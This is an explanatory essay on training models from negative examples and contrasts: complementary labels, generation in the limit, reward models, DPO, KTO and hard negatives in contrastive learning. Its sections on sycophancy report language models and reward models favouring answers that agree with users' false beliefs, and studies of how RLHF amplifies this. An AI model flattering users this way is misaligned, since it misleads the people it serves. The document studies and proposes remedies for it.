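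Each successive exclusion provides more information than the one before it. If an annotator rules out nine of ten equally likely classes for a photograph, one at a time, the first exclusion provides 0.15 bits and the last, which reduces two possibilities to one, provides one bit.

In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) studied how to train a classifier on *complementary labels*, each of which names one class that an item does not belong to. They wanted to reduce annotators' work, since an annotator can rule out one class without searching a long list for the right one. A longer list means this saves more work, but each label is less informative.

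A classifier can learn from exclusions because they form a pattern across many items. Suppose there are ten classes, and annotators label each photograph with one of the nine wrong classes, chosen at random. Of all photographs with a certain appearance, 70% show class 3 and 30% show class 5. Annotators can exclude class 3 only for the 30% that show class 5, and they do so one time in nine, so 3.3% of all the labels exclude class 3. Similarly, 7.8% exclude class 5, and 11.1% exclude each class that is never correct. Multiplying each figure by nine and subtracting the result from 100% recovers the original shares of 70%, 30% and zero.

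Ishida and colleagues proved that complementary labels alone can yield an unbiased estimate of the *classification risk*, the average loss a classifier would incur on the true labels. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples. Their proof requires a loss function with a particular symmetry. They also showed that complementary labels are easy to combine with ordinary ones.

Later work relaxed the restrictions. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) extended the estimate to any loss function and any model, and made it possible to choose between models without ordinarily labelled data. It also added a correction that keeps the estimate from going below zero. The arithmetic above can produce a negative value when the sample is small. If annotators happen to exclude a class in 12% of the sample, its estimated probability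 is 100% − 9 × 12% = −8%. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) let annotators exclude several classes for each item. The older methods worked well when these were split into single exclusions, but treating each set of exclusions as a whole worked better.

All such methods depend on how annotators choose what to exclude. If annotators always pick the most obviously wrong class, they may label every photograph of a cat "not an aeroplane" and never "not a dog", and the exclusions will not separate cats from dogs. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) argues that a different assumption about this choice is more practical. The calculation also needs a fixed list of classes, one of which is correct. A question to a chatbot has no such list, and ruling out one answer among billions tells the learner almost nothing unless it generalises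 from that exclusion.

### Producing good cases without knowing the boundary

A chatbot has to produce acceptable answers, which is a different task from stating which answers are acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied the task of producing answers in Gold's setting. The learner again sees only positive examples, in an order that an adversary chooses, but it now succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a member of the target it has not yet seen. They proved that a learner can do this for every family of infinite languages that can be put in a numbered list, including all such families for which identification is impossible.

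An example shows the gap between the two tasks. Suppose every candidate contains all the even numbers. One candidate adds 1, another adds 1 and 3, another adds 1, 3 and 5, and so on without end, and a final candidate adds all the odd numbers. Gold's adversary can stop any learner from identifying the target, but a generator can succeed without identifying it by outputting new even numbers forever.

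Most families have no such obvious safe core, so the generator has to find one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why it cannot always use the first candidate that fits the examples: it never moves past a candidate that is listed before the target and contains the whole target and more. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution. At each step, the generator builds a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in those before it. After *n* examples, it outputs a new string from the last candidate in the chain that is among the first *n* on the original list. Eventually the target enters the chain and stays there. Every later candidate in the chain is a subset of the target, so any string the generator takes from one is correct.

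This theorem shows that a cautious system can, in principle, reliably avoid bad outputs without negative examples. But this caution can limit breadth, because a generator that retreats to ever smaller subsets may never produce large parts of the target. In the example, it never outputs a new odd number, even if all the odd numbers are acceptable. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between validity and breadth, and notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether it is unavoidable. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) report in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that later work proved generation with breadth is harder than generation without it, and in some cases as hard as identification. They also cite theoretical work in which negative examples help a generator cover more of the target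 without errors.

### Detecting false outputs

Karbasi and colleagues studied a third task, judging someone else's outputs. They treat the target category as the set of all true statements, and a language model as the set of statements it can produce. A detector receives true statements one after another and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always answers correctly whether the language model can produce a false statement.

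Given only true statements, a detector can provably learn to spot a language model's false ones for exactly those families of categories that a learner can identify. Once a detector has identified the category of true statements, it can check the model's outputs against it. Conversely, a learner can use a detector by running it on each candidate category as though that category were a language model. Positive examples rule out every candidate that omits a truth, and the detector rules out every candidate that includes a falsehood, which positive examples could not do in Gold's proof.

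(The paper gives the multiples of each whole number as a family for which no detector exists. This appears to be a slip, because each category in that family has a tell-tale, as shown above. It does not affect the theorem.)

Adding labelled false statements makes detection possible for every family whose members can be put in a numbered list. The detector checks whether the language model would produce each false statement it receives. It reports no hallucination until it finds a statement the model would produce, and then it reports hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues describe the training data as containing both positive and negative examples, but this detector uses only the negative ones.

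The result is weaker support for teaching by exclusion than it might seem, because its guarantee requires every false statement in an endless list to reach the detector eventually, each with its own label. A verdict of "hallucinates" is certain as soon as the detector gives it, but later examples can always overturn a verdict of "does not hallucinate". The test also doesn't measure usefulness, so a language model that produced nothing would pass.

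### Contrast pairs that hide which side is which

A contrast pair normally tells the learner which of the two cases is in the category. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked what a learner can still learn if it is told that one case is in and the other is out, but not which is which. Such data arise when people find it easier, or less intrusive, to say that two items differ than to label either one.

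If the pairs don't show which item belongs to the category, a category and its complement produce exactly the same pairs, so no learner can tell them apart. Categories that aren't complements can also become indistinguishable. Suppose the target is one of two infinite sets, A and B, with no members in common. A single positive example would identify the target. But if every pair contains one member of A and one of B, the pairs fit both sets equally well, however many the learner sees.

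When the data contain no errors, any family that a learner can identify from undirected pairs can also be identified from positives alone, but some families that can be identified from positives cannot be identified from pairs. The learner is therefore worse off with pairs, even though half the items in them are negatives. Li and colleagues give the exact extra condition that pairs impose. If neither of two candidates contains the other, they must share at least one member and together cover every possible item. Few everyday categories meet this condition. For example, "polite answers" and "accurate answers" overlap, but some answers are neither polite nor accurate.

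Pairs work better than positive examples alone when the data contain mistakes. Suppose the category is everything except one unknown item. A stream of positive examples that may include one mistake can list every item, and that list fits every candidate category. With pairs, every correct pair must contain the excluded item. The learner can count how many pairs lack each item and identify a mistaken pair because it lacks the item that the others share. This works for any finite number of mistakes, even if the learner does not know the number.

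Undirected pairs can also be enough for generation before they identify the target. After one correct pair in the same family, the learner cannot determine which of the two items is the exception, but every other item must be in the category, so it can start producing those.

### Which assumptions hold for trained networks?

The theorems assume an endless supply of examples and require exact success, whereas a neural network trains on a finite set of examples, some of them mislabelled, and its developers want it to be mostly right. Johnson thinks such differences mean we can learn little about children from Gold's theorem. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but has no effect on the calculators people use.

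Karbasi and colleagues draw a stronger lesson for language models. Their detector has unlimited computing power, error-free examples and a sharp line between true and false, so they argue that a task it cannot do must be even harder in practice. They also say that their results hold when examples arrive at random, which would answer the objection that real data do not come from an adversary. It would not answer Johnson's point about exactness, because a detector that misses a language model's only false statement fails in the theorem, yet most developers would be very happy with it. Karbasi and colleagues themselves suggest studying a looser standard, in which the detector only has to notice when falsehoods exceed some threshold.

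The theorems that guarantee success are harder to apply in practice. Johnson shows that very few families remain identifiable if the learner must finish within a fixed number of positive examples, because that many examples can all fit two overlapping categories. Labeled examples also fail to separate two candidate categories when the training set lacks the items on which they differ. Finite families are an exception. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* describes a result of Kleinberg and Mullainathan that gives, for any finite family, a fixed number of distinct examples after which generation is always correct, whatever the target. But nobody knows how to write down a finite family that is sure to contain the category "acceptable answer".

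Li and colleagues proved that a learner can tolerate label errors, but only a finite number of them. If the number of mislabeled pairs can grow without limit, even extremely slowly, an adversary can make any two categories look alike. An annotator who mislabels one pair in a thousand will eventually exceed any finite limit, though ordinary errors do less damage than an adversary's. The theorems also usually assume that the learner remembers every example. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) drops this assumption.

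Even without these idealisations, if a network's version of the category is too broad, no number of correctly labelled positives will contradict it, and if it is too narrow, no number of correctly labelled negatives will. Only labels of the other kind or the network's defaults can correct the error. Language models get one such default from their initial training on text. The probabilities they give to possible continuations must add up to one, so raising the probability of the text they see lowers that of everything else. This is another case of learning from non-observation, and it lowers the probability of true but rare statements along with false ones.

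Karbasi and colleagues take their theorem on labelled falsehoods as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model loop that Lambert describes. But their detector relies on labels that definitively mark a statement as outside the category. Most of the human feedback in that loop consists of comparisons, which may not show that either statement is outside the category.

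## What does a reward model learn from comparisons?

An annotator who compares two answers says only which is better, yet a reward model must give every answer a score. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

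P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

If two answers to the worried parent score 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts a 0.73 probability that annotators will prefer the first. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

For each pair in the data, the training loss is −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), which is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser and large when it scores the winner well below. When the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first and 1.31 if the annotator picked the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

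The gradient of the loss is −(1 − σ(gap)) for the winner's score and +(1 − σ(gap)) for the loser's, where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Training therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal force, and that force equals the probability the model had given to the opposite result. It is 0.27 if the annotator picks the answer that scored 2, and 0.73 if the annotator picks the one that scored 1. If the winner was already 5 points ahead, it is 0.007. A comparison therefore changes the scores very little when the annotator agrees with a ranking the model was already confident in, and a mislabelled pair can change them the most.

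### The missing zero point

If two answers score 2 and 1, adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, so the predicted probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same. Scores of −8 and −9 would fit the data equally well. The added number can also differ between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Comparisons can therefore determine the order of answers to a prompt, and even the distances between their scores, but not which answers are acceptable.

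Training therefore raises the score of the less dangerous of the two answers about the feverish newborn, although neither is acceptable. The same happens when the policy learns from the scores. If the algorithm compares each of eight answers' scores with the average and all eight answers are dangerous, the least dangerous ones still become more probable. This is reasonable if the policy has to choose among those eight, but it is a serious defect if the policy could have asked a question, declined to answer or referred the parent to a nurse.

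One remedy is to let annotators reject all the answers they see. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this "outside option" to each comparison and fix its score at zero. An answer's score then equals the log-odds of an annotator choosing it over rejecting all the answers, so a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt". Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already let annotators mark both answers as invalid, but its creators discarded those cases before training.

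A reward model with a zero point still makes errors. Rho and Lee drew several answers to each of 1,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest score. The number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as acceptable rose from 104 with one draw to 210 with 32, because each extra draw gives a bad answer another chance to score too high. Average quality also rose. When they raised the threshold to allow for the number of draws, and checked answers against it after every 16 draws, these errors fell to 63 with little loss of average quality. The test was small. A model with 270 million parameters wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added noise took the place of the annotator.

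*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes abstaining among the responses being compared. Abstaining ranks above any attempted answer when the legal documents supplied with a question cannot support an answer, and below any attempt when they can. Faithfulness and correctness decide only between responses that both attempt an answer or both abstain. This ranking is useful for unanswerable questions, but it also places a wrong answer to an answerable question above abstaining.

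Even the way a reward model ranks answers to a single prompt can depend on which answers the annotators saw. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. If all three pairs are equally common, the answers get equal scores. If B is far more common than A or C, nearly every pair of different answers includes B, so A scores well above B and C scores well below it. The reward model then predicts that annotators prefer A to C with probability 0.94, although the true probability is 0.2.

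### Using the contrast without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, takes advantage of the same missing constant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually seeks high reward while keeping the policy close to a *reference model*, the model from before this stage of training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out how to get from that goal to a loss that needs no separate reward model:

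1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(*r*/β), then divides by a number *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.
2. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(policy probability / reference probability) + β log *Z*.
3. *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and drops out of the gap between them.
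4. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives −log σ(β log(winner's ratio) − β log(loser's ratio)), where each ratio is the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's.

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method and reports that it matches or outperforms existing methods based on reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning.

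DPO also lacks a zero point, because its loss depends only on how much the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the ratio between them rises by a factor of four. If training instead halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth, the ratio rises by the same factor, so the loss is identical. In the second case, both answers lose probability to answers that nobody compared.

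*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) drops the pairs and uses single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, is named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, KTO calculates how far the policy has raised or lowered the answer's log-probability compared with the reference model. The reference point is the average of this change over the policy's own outputs. Training pushes desirable answers above this average and undesirable ones below it. Removing the reference point lowered the trained model's score by 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics and by 3.6 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

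KTO's training updates shrink for answers far from the reference point in either direction. This makes KTO less sensitive to wrong labels, but it can also keep it from learning correct examples that are difficult. With Bradley–Terry, by contrast, the pairs the model gets most wrong have the strongest effect.

Labels of this kind could in principle supply the missing line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made theirs by splitting up existing comparisons and labelling every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. Their results show that training can work without pairs, but not how much real judgements of acceptability would add.

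KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model still outperformed its DPO counterpart. But they gave each remaining desirable answer 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable one, so with one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, the desirable side carried a third more weight in total. The experiment therefore shows that fewer good examples can be enough if training weights them heavily, but not that a model can learn mostly from bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the desirable side more weight, because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, but they suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

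### Whatever separates the two sides

A comparison doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing one answer over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example in which the chosen answer is cautious and cites uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. The annotator may have cared only about the caveat, but the pair equally supports "longer is better" and "sound cautious". Features that both answers share cancel out when their scores are compared, so the model can learn to reward any feature that tends to differ between winners and losers, whether or not it made the winners better.

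The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs in terms of 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or less assertive than the other. They then predicted the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a weighted sum of these features as the gap in scores. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win, though no single feature changed the probability of a win by more than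 about 6%.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. But the persuasive answer also gave an argument, while the correction gave no explanation, so the two differed in more than agreement. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, though on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The 45% figure is better evidence than the 95% figure of a preference for agreement, or at least of a failure to tell persuasive falsehoods from the truth. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the truthful explanations less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

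*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this account by re-examining three preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model could therefore learn to favour agreement partly from pairs in which the user was right, and then favour it when the user is wrong.

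### How training amplifies agreement

A small bias in the reward model's scores can become a large one in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how large, starting from the same formula for the best policy as DPO. In this formula, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(strength × reward), where "strength" measures how hard training pursues the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The change in how often the policy shows a behavior equals the covariance between that behavior and the multiplier, divided by the multiplier's average, both computed under the original policy. Sycophancy therefore rises when answers that agree with the user have a higher average multiplier than answers that correct the user.

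Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Agreeing answers score 1 and correcting answers score 0. Training at a strength of 1 multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by 2.72 and leaves the correcting answers unchanged. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the model agrees 40% of the time. If it had started at 1%, the same training would raise the rate to 2.7%. This training therefore does much less harm to a model that already corrects users reliably.

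Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the annotators. It can come only from pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. When the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average difference has the same sign as the average log-odds with which annotators prefer agreement in those pairs. This average can favour correction even when agreement wins more often. Suppose there are ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correcting answer. Nine of the agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so outrageous that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09, slightly in favour of correction.

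Very weak training on these scores makes the model slightly less sycophantic. But at a strength of 1, the outrageous answer almost disappears, the other nine become more common, and the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 25%. The annotators' firm rejection of one bad answer suppressed that answer but did not discourage the milder ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those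 prompts and fell on the others. This fits the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove which penalty keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the policy as little as possible. In the example with ten agreeing answers, that penalty is 0.30. The penalty adds an exclusion rule to the comparisons, and applying it requires a way to detect both that the answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. It also only returns the model to its original 20%. The researchers have not tested the penalty, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

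### Building the contrast on purpose

If a reward model learns whatever separates winners from losers, developers can try to control that difference. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) does this with two prompts, one asking the model for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. Each prompt gives this instruction in brackets just before the reply begins. The reply to the "harmless" prompt automatically counts as the winner. The researchers keep the wording of the prompts as similar as possible so that the replies will differ mainly in how harmful they are.

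The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, samples two replies to the same prompt and has a language model pick the better one. The replies are often too similar to judge. In one example, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone, both replies help, and the model still prefers one with a probability of 0.577. RLCD trades some of these close cases for more accurate labels.

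Human evaluators compared the resulting models, giving each pair of methods ratings that add up to 9. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the training pairs, RLCD beat AI feedback by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. When a 30-billion-parameter model, which is a stronger judge, generated them, RLCD led by only 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness.

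Yang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate only the replies to the positive prompts. With the smaller generator, RLCD outscored this model by 5.73 to 3.27 on helpfulness but only by 4.51 to 4.49 on harmlessness. This fits poorly with the view of Cheng, who expects exclusion to work best for harms and exempts helpfulness. But it is only one result, and besides using negatives, RLCD also uses reinforcement learning, which the imitation method does not.

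Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, argue that existing datasets contain too few real negatives. They scored the replies in hh-rlhf with a public reward model and found that the two scores in a pair differed by more than 1.0 in only about 25% of pairs, and by more than 5.0 in fewer than 0.5%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 1.0 corresponds to the 73% preference in the opening example. In one pair they cite, both replies to "Do hats keep you warmer in the winter?" are reasonable, but the dataset marks one as rejected.

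Qiao and colleagues' method, NEAT, uses two prompts throughout training: a positive one, and one that tells the model to act as a "helpless and harmful chatbot" so that it produces worse replies. A reward model ranks all the replies. The loss trains the model to imitate the best reply, make higher-ranked replies more probable than lower-ranked ones, and make the worst reply less probable. Qiao and colleagues report significant improvements in alignment. One of their main measures was the average score from a reward model, which is weaker evidence than independent human ratings would be because they trained on the same kind of signal.

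The negative prompt is an instruction to write replies that are misleading, unhelpful and contrary to common sense all at once. The resulting contrast is large but hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that obviously bad rejected answers may teach a reward model coarse preferences about refusal or format, but not subtle truthfulness.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds much narrower contrasts. Its method, Crome, first lists the attributes that should determine quality for a task. A language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the better version is labelled the winner. Other pairs differ only in features that should not matter, and these are labelled as ties. The ties teach the reward model what to ignore, which ordinary comparisons rarely do. For sycophancy, a developer could pair two equally accurate answers,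 one warmer towards the user, and label them a tie. The method is limited by the quality of the attribute list and by the rewriting model's ability to change one attribute without changing the others.

A contrast may also fail to expose the mistake in an answer, and so mislead, if the negative example contains a different kind of error. *RLCSD* (2026) describes a training signal based on how a model's support for each word of a solution changes when it sees a correct hint instead of an incorrect one, which serves as the negative example. In the cases *RLCSD* examines, averaging over several incorrect hints cut the rate at which the signal pointed the wrong way from 51% to under 8%.

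### Learning from two weak answers

If the contrast matters so much, the winning answer might not need to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) by training models on pairs of answers from weaker models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the winners lowered the average to 56.1, while using DPO to train it on the same winners paired with their losers raised the average to 64.5. A 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and fell to 54.0 with imitation but rose to 59.0 with DPO.

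Another experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers as winners and the smaller model's answers as losers. The average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, so the gain depended on the direction of the contrast and not just on further training.

The gains are small, but the method is cheap. Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time, was trained on answers that much larger models wrote and GPT-4o scored, and the scoring cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model and paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, always treating the larger model's answer as better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. The method still required that the preferred answers not be much worse than what the model in training could already write.

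A simpler experiment shows more clearly how contrasts differ from examples. The researchers took a model that wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer and trained it on answers that had only two or three:

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 3 | 6.1 |

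Imitation pulled the model towards three sections. The contrast taught it that more sections are better, and it then turned nearly every word into a heading. A strong model can improve on weak examples because it can already produce better answers than the ones it sees, and the contrast shows it which direction is better. But no pair showed that an answer can have too many sections. Pairs that favour cautious medical answers over less cautious ones carry the same risk, because none of them would show that sending every feverish child to hospital is too cautious. An approved answer that advises a parent to monitor the child at home would at least show that caution has a limit.

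## Which negative examples teach the most?

A contrast pair can teach a model any feature that separates its two sides, so much depends on how the negative is chosen. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, offered an early answer around 1970 with a program that learned what an arch is from toy blocks. A teacher showed the program one arch and then a series of other structures, saying of each whether it was an arch. Winston, in *Lecture 15*, a class he taught at MIT, goes through the lesson step by step:

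| The teacher shows | Label | The program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks with a white block across the top | Arch | This is the starting description |
| The same blocks, with the uprights no longer supporting the top | Near miss | The uprights *must* support the top |
| The uprights pushed together under the top | Near miss | The uprights *must not* touch |
| The first arch with a red top | Arch | The top can be white or red |
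| The first arch with a blue top | Arch | The top can be any colour, if there are only three |
| The first arch with a wedge on top | Arch | The top can be a rectangular block or a wedge |

Each near miss narrows the concept by adding a "must" or a "must not", and each further positive example widens it. The program compares two descriptions, finds one kind of difference, and takes that difference to be the reason for the label, so it learns something definite every time. A structure with both a blue top and no supports would have left two possible reasons for the label.

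The program gets a lot of help from its teacher, who already knows what an arch is and changes one thing at a time. Winston also helped by choosing the terms of the descriptions, which cover support, contact, colour and shape but leave out height and surface blemishes. Nobody has such a short list of terms for describing answers to a worried parent, although Crome, the method that rewrites answers one attribute at a time, includes an attempt to draw one up for each task.

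### How much more a hard negative counts

Neural networks usually learn from large numbers of negatives that no teacher has picked. In *contrastive learning*, a form of metric learning, the network receives an item such as a photograph, a positive such as another crop of the same photograph, and many negatives, which are often just other photographs. It learns to represent the item as more similar to the positive than to the negatives. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named the usual loss InfoNCE. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, analyse this version of it:

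loss = −log [ e^(*s*₊/τ) / (e^(*s*₊/τ) + Σ e^(*s*ₖ/τ)) ]

Here *s*₊ is the item's similarity to the positive, *s*ₖ is its similarity to negative number *k*, and the sum runs over all the negatives. The *temperature*, τ, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the positive among all the candidates. With a single negative, this is the Bradley–Terry loss again, where each score is a similarity divided by τ.

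Suppose the temperature is 0.1, and the line-up contains the positive, one hard negative that looks much like the item, and one easy negative that doesn't:

| | Similarity | e^(similarity/0.1) | Probability of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.731 |
| Hard negative | 0.7 | 1,097 | 0.269 |
| Easy negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0007 |

The loss is −log 0.731, or 0.31. Training pushes each negative away with a force proportional to its probability, so it pushes the hard negative about 400 (e⁶) times as strongly as the easy one. It also pulls the positive closer with a force equal to all the pushes combined. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio between the two pushes would be only 3.3.

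Wang and Liu tested two extreme versions of the loss. The network learned nothing useful when the loss considered only the single nearest negative. Giving every negative the same weight let it learn, but it did clearly worse than with the ordinary loss. It became competitive with the ordinary loss when they kept the equal weights but discarded all except the hardest negatives. This is good evidence that the emphasis on hard negatives accounts for much of the method's success.

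Easy negatives can also stop a model from learning. *LLM2IR* (2026) describes turning language models into *retrievers*, which find the documents that answer a query by comparing representations. Without hard negatives, the training loss fell to zero after the first batch. Each positive pair was cropped from the same document, so the model may have matched them by overlapping text rather than meaning.

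### The hardest negatives are often positives

Photographs drawn at random from an unlabelled collection to serve as negatives may be positives. If the collection contains ten equally common kinds of object, about one in ten of the "negatives" for a photograph of a dog will also show a dog. Training then teaches the model to represent the two dogs as less alike. This error comes from treating an unlabelled case as a negative, as Dignāga's learner does in relying on mere non-observation.

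Choosing harder negatives increases the share of false negatives. Suppose 1,000 random photographs include 100 dogs, and the network rates half of the dogs and 2% of the other photographs as very similar to the original dog photograph. A search for hard negatives will return 50 dogs and 18 other things, so about 74% will be false negatives, compared with 10% of the random photographs. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) say that a good negative should belong to a different class and that the network should currently find it similar to the original. Without labels, following the second principle makes the first harder to satisfy.

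A low temperature has much the same effect as a search for hard negatives, because it pushes an item away mainly from its nearest neighbours. Wang and Liu trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a temperature of 0.07 the network spread the photographs out fairly evenly, while at 0.2 it kept similar ones in clusters. They call this a dilemma, because a network has to separate different items while letting items of the same kind stay close together.

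Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives without identifying them. Their method treats a random sample as a mixture of same-class and different-class items and subtracts the same-class contribution. Suppose 10% of all photographs share the original's class, and the term e^(similarity/τ) averages 2.3 over random photographs and 5 over known positives. The average over true negatives is then (2.3 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.9, or 2.0, and the loss uses 2.0 instead of 2.3. This resembles the correction for complementary labels, and here too a small sample can produce an impossible value, so the method sets a minimum for the estimate.

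The correction improved accuracy by 4.26% on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. On a set with 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 73.58% to 74.6%. A smaller gain makes sense there, because a random photograph is less likely to share the original's class. The corrected loss also did better on four of six tests of sentence representations.

The method relies on positive information both for the 5, which it estimates from positive examples, and for the 10%, which someone has to estimate or guess. Robinson and colleagues combine the same correction with extra weight for similar negatives. They let the user set the strength of that weighting because the correction is only approximate and its errors do more damage as the negatives get harder.

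Developers of retrievers have the same trouble even though they start from labelled data. *ARHN* (2026) traces it partly to incomplete annotation, which leaves relevant passages unlabelled, so training counts them as negatives. A common remedy is to discard candidate negatives that score too close to the positive. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching images of pages, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. In the worked example, the cut-off would be 0.76, so the hard negative at 0.7 would stay. The filter would discard a page at 0.78, whether it was an unlabelled positive or the kind of near miss Winston's teacher would have chosen.

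Filtering the negatives with a better model can reduce this loss. In *Reason to Contrast* (2026), filtering with a separate reranking model instead of an embedding model raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter retriever from 74.0% to 74.7%. Randomly chosen negatives brought no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Stopping at the first difference

Even correctly labelled negatives can teach a network the wrong distinction. Once the network finds any feature that reliably separates the positive from the negatives, the negatives' probabilities fall towards zero, and so does the training signal for learning other differences. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*. Sycophancy may arise in a similar way.

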